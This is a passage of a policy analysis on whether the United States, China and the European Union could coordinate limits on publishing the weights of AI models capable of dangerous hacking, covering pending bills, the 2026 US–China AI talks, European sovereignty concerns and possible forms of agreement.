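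A ban on using Chinese models would do little to stop attackers, who would ignore it. The No Adversarial AI Act, a narrower bipartisan bill described by MeriTalk, would keep federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models without special approval. That could protect government data, but it would not change what Moonshot publishes. Setting conditions on access to the American market might change that. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring every model, American or Chinese, to pass the same assessments before companies can offer it in the United States. Chinese developers would then have a commercial reason to stay below the limit, provided the assessments measured danger and left out politics.

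Congress is also considering bills that could stop an American release. In September, Senate negotiators drafted one that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more that had appeared by early December.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What the government could do |
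|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the licence that a developer would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

A power to block releases would presumably cover weights. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, including one Republican. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, and by then open-weight models would probably have matched today's best closed ones.

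President Trump's position leaves room for a narrow rule. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). The two remarks are hard to turn into a policy, but a limit would meet his condition about China if it also bound Moonshot and DeepSeek, and not if it bound only American developers.

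Meanwhile, his administration is demanding more of frontier developers. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. If that demand applies to Meta and Amazon, the auditors could test open-weight models before release without a new law.

### Europe's reasons for wanting open models

European governments worry about depending on American companies as well as Chinese ones. They want technological sovereignty, the ability to run essential technology without a foreign supplier's permission. With open weights, a hospital or ministry can keep running a model even if the developer's government imposes sanctions.

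The Commission has built this preference into its industrial policy. Its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encouraged public bodies to buy European AI, with an emphasis on open source. In an earlier competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, the Commission gave four small companies time on public supercomputers and expected them in return to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research.

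The sums have since grown. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in November 2026 that Europe planned seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion (Xinhua, November 2026, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*). The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030 (EUbusiness, November 2026, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*). Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States has 75% today.

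Mistral is the main European company that could turn this capacity into a competitive open-weight model. France's public investment bank is among its shareholders, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in it in 2025, and the French armed forces have agreed to use its models on infrastructure that France controls. By one count that Hedlin cites, France produced one significant AI model in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. A rule that stopped a Mistral release would therefore set back much of Europe's open-weight effort.

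### Where sovereignty conflicts with the EU's safety rules

The conflict goes back to the drafting of the AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, after Mistral lobbied against strict rules. They lost that argument, at least for the most capable models. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Mistral signed the Code of Practice later that month, so its public complaints are a poor guide to whether it will cooperate.

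The Act is easiest on open-source developers whose models don't pose systemic risk, so a European company loses that advantage just as its models become good enough to compete with Kimi. The gigafactories will bring that point closer. The Commission expects each to have about 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the centre uses 40% of that capacity, a training run would reach the Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk in:

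10²⁵ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds

That is about three days. Almost any serious attempt to train a leading model at a gigafactory would bring its developer under the Act's stricter duties.

The Commission would enforce those duties through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models but also helps build up the European AI industry, so officials could come under pressure to be lenient with Mistral. If they were also strict with Chinese developers, Beijing would have a reason to dismiss the European threshold as protectionism.

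Sovereignty does not always require public weights, however. Mistral could license a private copy of a dangerous model to a European ministry or bank, which would run it on its own servers. The buyer would be almost as independent as if the weights were public, but attackers would have to steal them. Universities and small companies would lose more, because they are less likely to get such a licence.

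### What each government gains

A government that restrains only its own developers gains time until someone else publishes an equally capable model. By Raschka's measure on 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier and the best American one 177 days:

177 − 93 = 84 days

If Washington had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher. If Beijing had stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi, that level of capability might have arrived about twelve weeks later, assuming American developers kept to the same pace. The scores measure general ability, so the gap for hacking could be different.

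| Government | Its own developers alone withhold | Developers everywhere withhold |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Little safety while stronger Chinese weights are public, and some users lost to China | Fewer tools for attackers, and less cheap competition for its closed models |
| China | Perhaps twelve weeks' delay, at the cost of foreign users and influence | Safer banks and power companies, but a weaker challenge to American closed models |
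| European Union | Almost no delay, and a weaker Mistral | Safer public services and businesses, but more dependence on American APIs |

The United States has the most to gain commercially from a rule that binds everyone, because OpenAI and Anthropic would face less competition from free models. American support for a shared threshold is therefore more plausible than the country's enthusiasm for open weights suggests, but Chinese companies also have a reason to suspect American motives.

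The European Union would gain security while restricting few developers of its own, since only one of the twelve leading developers is European. Its users would bear the main burden. A European company that now runs Kimi on its own servers might have to rent a comparable model from an American provider, so Brussels would have good reason to insist that withheld models remain available under private licences.

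China would give up the most, because it has more leading open-weight developers than anyone else, and less computing power to serve customers who could no longer download their models. Even so, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see it moving towards security reviews for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive. If they are right, Beijing may accept some of these losses for its own reasons. But it would still have little reason to promise them to foreigners without getting something in return. An obvious request would be secure access to the American market, which Washington has not yet decided whether to restrict.

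## Must governments do the coordinating?

Twelve developers would have to keep to a shared release threshold. Five are American, six are Chinese, and the other, Mistral, answers to France and the European Union. In principle, an agreement between governments would be much simpler than one between firms, because the American and Chinese governments have authority over eleven of the twelve. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has said anything publicly about when developers should withhold weights.

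### What only a government can do

A government can bind companies that would not volunteer. Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Chinese industry's own, but a law would cover it as well as other developers.

Fewer parties would also have to keep their word. Twelve developers that were each 95% reliable had only a 54% chance of all complying. If the United States, China and the EU each kept an agreement with the same 95% probability, independently of the others, the chance that all three would is:

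0.95³ ≈ 0.86

An agreement between governments assumes that each can make its own developers obey, which depends on the penalty. Suppose that publishing a model above the limit would earn a company $100 million, and that a regulator could prove the breach half the time. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make the release unprofitable. California's maximum of $1 million is far too small. The EU's 3% of worldwide turnover would be enough for a company with $10 billion in sales, which would owe $300 million, but not for one with $2 billion. Deterring a start-up with a strong model and few customers would require some other penalty, such as losing access to a market.

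Governments also know things that developers don't. Intelligence agencies learn which software flaws attackers are using and which steps real weapons programmes have failed at, so they can design tests around them. In 2025 Anthropic built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions with help from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons. Classified knowledge helps a government check its own developers, but it does little to reassure a rival, because Washington is very unlikely to show Beijing a test based on such secrets.

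A legal order would also remove most of the antitrust risk that developers run when they promise each other to hold back.

Supporters of government coordination tend to overlook how governments' own interests and changes of policy could undermine it. Intelligence agencies want good hacking tools for themselves and may prefer that nobody describe a new capability in public. The American rules on DNA screening lasted about a year before a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace them.

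### What firms can do sooner

A company can adopt a release threshold as soon as its management agrees to one. Developers are also the first to see a dangerous skill, often while a model is still in training, and they know which data and methods produced it. A legislature that wrote today's best hacking test into a statute would probably have to amend it within a year. The EU and California have avoided this problem by making companies write their own thresholds, so their laws rely on the developers' technical work.

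Firms might also reach a common rule by copying each other, without a treaty. The best test of this so far is the policies Chinese developers adopted in late 2026. Between August and early December, five of the six leading Chinese developers, all but MiniMax, took some step towards restraint without any known order from Beijing.

Some of this looks like imitation, since Tencent's and Alibaba's plans resemble Moonshot's. But the firms also faced the same proposed export ban and wave of cyberattacks, so they could have reached similar decisions independently.

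The practice spread without anyone attaching a number to it, and no two of these companies have named the same test or limit. Neither Meta nor Amazon is known to have cited a Chinese policy when it published its strongest open model that autumn. The steps also required fairly little sacrifice, since Moonshot kept most of its model's hacking skill and Z.ai eventually published. A harder test will come when one of these firms has a model clearly better at hacking than anything people can download, and has to withhold its weights while a competitor is a few weeks behind.

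Rival developers in one country can therefore copy each other's restraint faster than any government has acted, but this copying has not yet produced a shared threshold for withholding weights.

### The talks from Beijing to Washington

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese leaders agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva two years earlier to talk about AI, but there was no follow-up meeting.

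At the summit, both sides said they wanted "strategic stability", but they did not mean the same thing by it. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and found that Washington described a set of practical deals, while Beijing described a doctrine. Diplomats can tolerate such ambiguity for years, but a release threshold would have to be clear enough for a developer to know whether its model exceeds it.

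Trade negotiators took charge of the subject. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cited Reuters, a practical reason was that the two trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel. The analysis predicted that the talks would therefore lean towards export controls and the governance of models. The arrangement has kept the talks going, but it also lets either side trade AI safety for concessions on other issues, such as tariffs and farm purchases. Any serious discussion of a threshold for withholding weights would have to include people who test models for a living.

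In July there was some sign that the September talks would cover open models. The headline of Li (2026), *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, listed "open-source risks" among the topics, along with frontier models and the theft of intellectual property. Asia Times (2026) expected frontier models and intellectual property theft to lead the agenda, and reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. Former American officials supported the talks partly for strategic reasons, arguing that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. It is hard to ask a rival for its test results through a channel that each side values partly for intelligence.

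By September the United States had shifted its agenda towards cyberattacks. It wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed attacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). It also planned to raise the misuse of AI agents and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, as Nikkei had reported.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the proposal as a way to communicate, well short of a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, although they are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. *China, US hold first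 dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations.

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed that week, and Beijing accepted the proposal. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents alongside the American one, still uses "AI" but is otherwise nearly identical.

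Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The summit brought no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts valued the working groups it created.

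The channel could still be useful for open weights if both governments chose to include planned releases. Beijing should hear about some releases in advance through its export registration, and could pass the warning on to Washington. Washington would have less to share in return, because its pre-release review excludes open-weight models. A notice that arrived after the weights were published would help defenders prepare but could not stop anyone from downloading the model.

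### What came out of Shenzhen

Bessent came closest to discussing thresholds in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Any release threshold needs such tests, and Bessent's phrase would cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. But he described only an exchange of methods, and the governments could explain how they test models without saying which results would stop a release.

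Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the end of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control.

The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention military decisions, although its general line about human control is compatible with Bessent's statement. In 2024, Xi and Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

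Trump gave a third version in an NBC interview. He said that both leaders were very interested in the subject and thought some minimum guardrails would be good, but that they had not discussed what the minimum was. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports these remarks, which are weaker than the agreement in its headline.

None of these accounts mentions open weights, a capability limit or the exchange on testing that Bessent had promised nine days earlier. They also don't mention a separate session of the AI dialogue, which both governments had planned for November at the latest. Officials may have discussed any of this privately. Li's July headline is the only public sign that open models were ever expected on an agenda, and there is no public record of thresholds for releasing them appearing on one.

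Three days before the leaders met, the United States made agreement harder by tightening China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi made warm gestures at the meeting, but the disputes over chips and export controls continued (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. If that is the administration's settled view, it regards Chinese open weights as a reason to compete and will see less value in a limit that both sides observe.

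In September, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

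### Would the pacing and red-line proposals cover published weights?

Outside the official talks, several groups have asked governments to coordinate on dangerous AI. Most of them had closed laboratories in mind.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Such tools might show whether a company was training a powerful new model, while anyone can already see whether it has published the weights. Pacing development would therefore limit open releases only indirectly, by delaying the models whose release would cause concern. Trump showed little interest in a slower race, and ABC News quoted him in September as saying,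 "Whoever wins with AI wins."

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a fuller plan for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

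None of these measures is specific to published weights. A power to block training could stop a dangerous open model before it had weights to publish. But a model can be safe enough to train and sell behind filters yet too dangerous to publish, so Amodei's plan would need a separate test for that case.

The waiting period could even work against defenders if it applied only to closed laboratories. On Raschka's general index, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. If a 90-day wait delayed the next closed model by the full 90 days and open-weight developers kept their pace, the gap would shrink to:

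93 − 90 = 3 days

The actual effect would be smaller, because laboratories would keep working during the wait and open-weight developers learn a good deal from closed models. Still, if a rule slows the leading developers but not the followers who publish their weights, everyone gets less warning.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself. The charge is partly plausible for open weights, since strict limits on publishing them would bring Anthropic customers. It is less plausible for the plan as a whole, which would slow Anthropic's own research and let outsiders watch it. Giving Meta, Mistral and other open-weight developers a say in the limits would answer Sacks better than Anthropic's assurance that it means well.

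The Global Call for AI Red Lines is broader. More than 200 prominent scientists, former politicians and others launched it at the United Nations in September 2025, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. They suggested, for example, a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, which would cover releasing the weights of a sufficiently capable model. The call left negotiators to decide how capable a model would have to be. The American government opposed the whole approach. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council the week of the launch that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. On 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, no agreement was in view.

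Chinese and Western scientists have found it easier to agree. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and others since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines against, among other things, AI systems that could carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by themselves or substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that countries could verify.

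These red lines apply to what a model can do, so they would cover open and closed models alike, but that breadth is also a weakness in a release threshold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's models, and closed laboratories have arguably already passed the line on hacking. A ban on building such a model is therefore hard to enforce without asking those laboratories to give up their best products, though developers could still keep to a narrower ban on publishing its weights. The scientists can't bind any company or government, but they have shown that experts from both countries can agree on the wording and meaning of a red line on hacking.

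### Three ways for governments to coordinate

Governments could write similar rules separately, accept each other's tests, or negotiate a shared limit. Each option would require more trust than the one before.

| Form | Trust needed | How each side would check | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national rules | Little: each government acts for its own reasons | Download and test what the other's developers publish | Months in China; longer in the United States, where Congress would have to act |
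| Mutual recognition of tests | Confidence in the other side's testers | Both test the same models and compare scores | One to several years |
| A negotiated limit | Confidence that the other side will enforce it for years | Agreed tests before release, with a procedure for disputes | Months for a political promise, years for a treaty |

Governments could start with parallel rules. China could tighten its export licensing and the EU could ask for clearer limits under the AI Act, both without a new law, but the United States would need to pass one.

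Under parallel rules, the loosest limit would apply everywhere, because weights cross borders. On the hypothetical danger scale used earlier, suppose that the EU sets its limit at 65, the United States at 70 and China at 75. Anyone in the world could then download a Chinese model that scores 74. American and European developers would quickly notice and ask for the same limit. Parallel rules work only if the governments also watch each other and move towards the same figure, but they can do that without signing anything.

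Mutual recognition means that Washington would accept a result from a Chinese tester, and Beijing one from an American tester, without repeating the work. Each country could still set its own limit. American and European drug regulators do something similar with factory inspections, but getting there was slow, even though their governments were friendly and the factories were much alike. They first tried in 1998 as part of a wider agreement, but that part stalled. They made a serious second attempt years later, and the American regulator finished approving the inspectorates of all the EU's member states in July 2019.

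Testing models whose weights are already public would be an easy way to begin. An American and a Chinese team could both download GLM 5.3 and Muse Spark Open, run the same hacking tests and find out why their scores differed. Neither would have to hand over unpublished weights, which would avoid most of the problems with export controls and trade secrets. The British and American government institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together. For the most sensitive step, retraining a model to hack, each team could share its score but not its methods. These tests would also give the exchange that Bessent promised a concrete task, though similar scores on published models would not prove that either side would report honestly on an unpublished one.

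A limit negotiated by governments would give developers the most assurance, because each government would be responsible for its own developers. Governments could also agree quickly if their leaders settled for a political promise. In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal commercial secrets, weeks after Washington had threatened sanctions. The security company FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in 2014, before the promise. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The two governments had set up talks on cybercrime but had no way to determine jointly whether an attack was a breach.

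A release threshold would be easier to check than that promise, because developers announce their releases while spies hide their intrusions. Both governments could test the published weights, but by then the release could not be undone. An effective limit would therefore need tests before release, and those require much of the trust that mutual recognition is meant to build.

An agreement on weights would also have to change as models and defences did. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on its list without ratifying a new treaty, and they restrict trade in those chemicals with countries outside the protocol. An agreement on weights could give a technical committee similar power to revise the tests and the limit. Even so, negotiating a treaty could take much longer than the four to seven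 months in which open-weight developers have been catching up with closed ones on hacking. The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the framework convention for the ozone layer, and took effect fifteen months later.

Governments do not have to act first, and waiting for them would probably cause delays. The developers and their testers can write the test and apply it to the next few releases while officials are still comparing methods. Governments are harder to replace later, when a company that has kept the rule sees a competitor break it and asks why it should keep complying.

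### Europe's place in a bilateral deal

The Super Intelligence Dialogue includes only the United States and China, not the European Union. A deal between the two governments would cover eleven of the twelve leading developers but leave Mistral free to publish the weights of models above the limit. Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to accept that for long, even if Mistral's models were some way below the limit when they signed.

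The European Commission could solve the problem by adopting the American and Chinese limit as its benchmark for unacceptable risk under the AI Act. The limit would then bind Mistral and give the EU legal power over American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe. The Commission might reasonably object to enforcing a limit it had no part in choosing, particularly if the United States and China had chosen it to suit their own models.

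The EU would do better to join at the testing stage. Its AI Office receives safety documents from providers in several countries and has already worked with Concordia AI, so both the American and Chinese sides have some reason to listen to it. Britain, which is outside the EU, has none of the twelve developers but has one of the most experienced testing institutes. Either the AI Office or the British institute could help compare American and Chinese test results. China may not see them as neutral, since the British institute has so far tested Chinese models together with its American counterpart.

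Beijing says it prefers a larger forum. When a reporter asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI globally, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN would give Europe and nearly every other country a seat, but Washington has rejected central control by such bodies, and agreeing on a technical limit there would be slow. No one has yet convened a smaller group of the United States, China, the EU and Britain, which would include the governments of all twelve developers and most of the experienced government testers.
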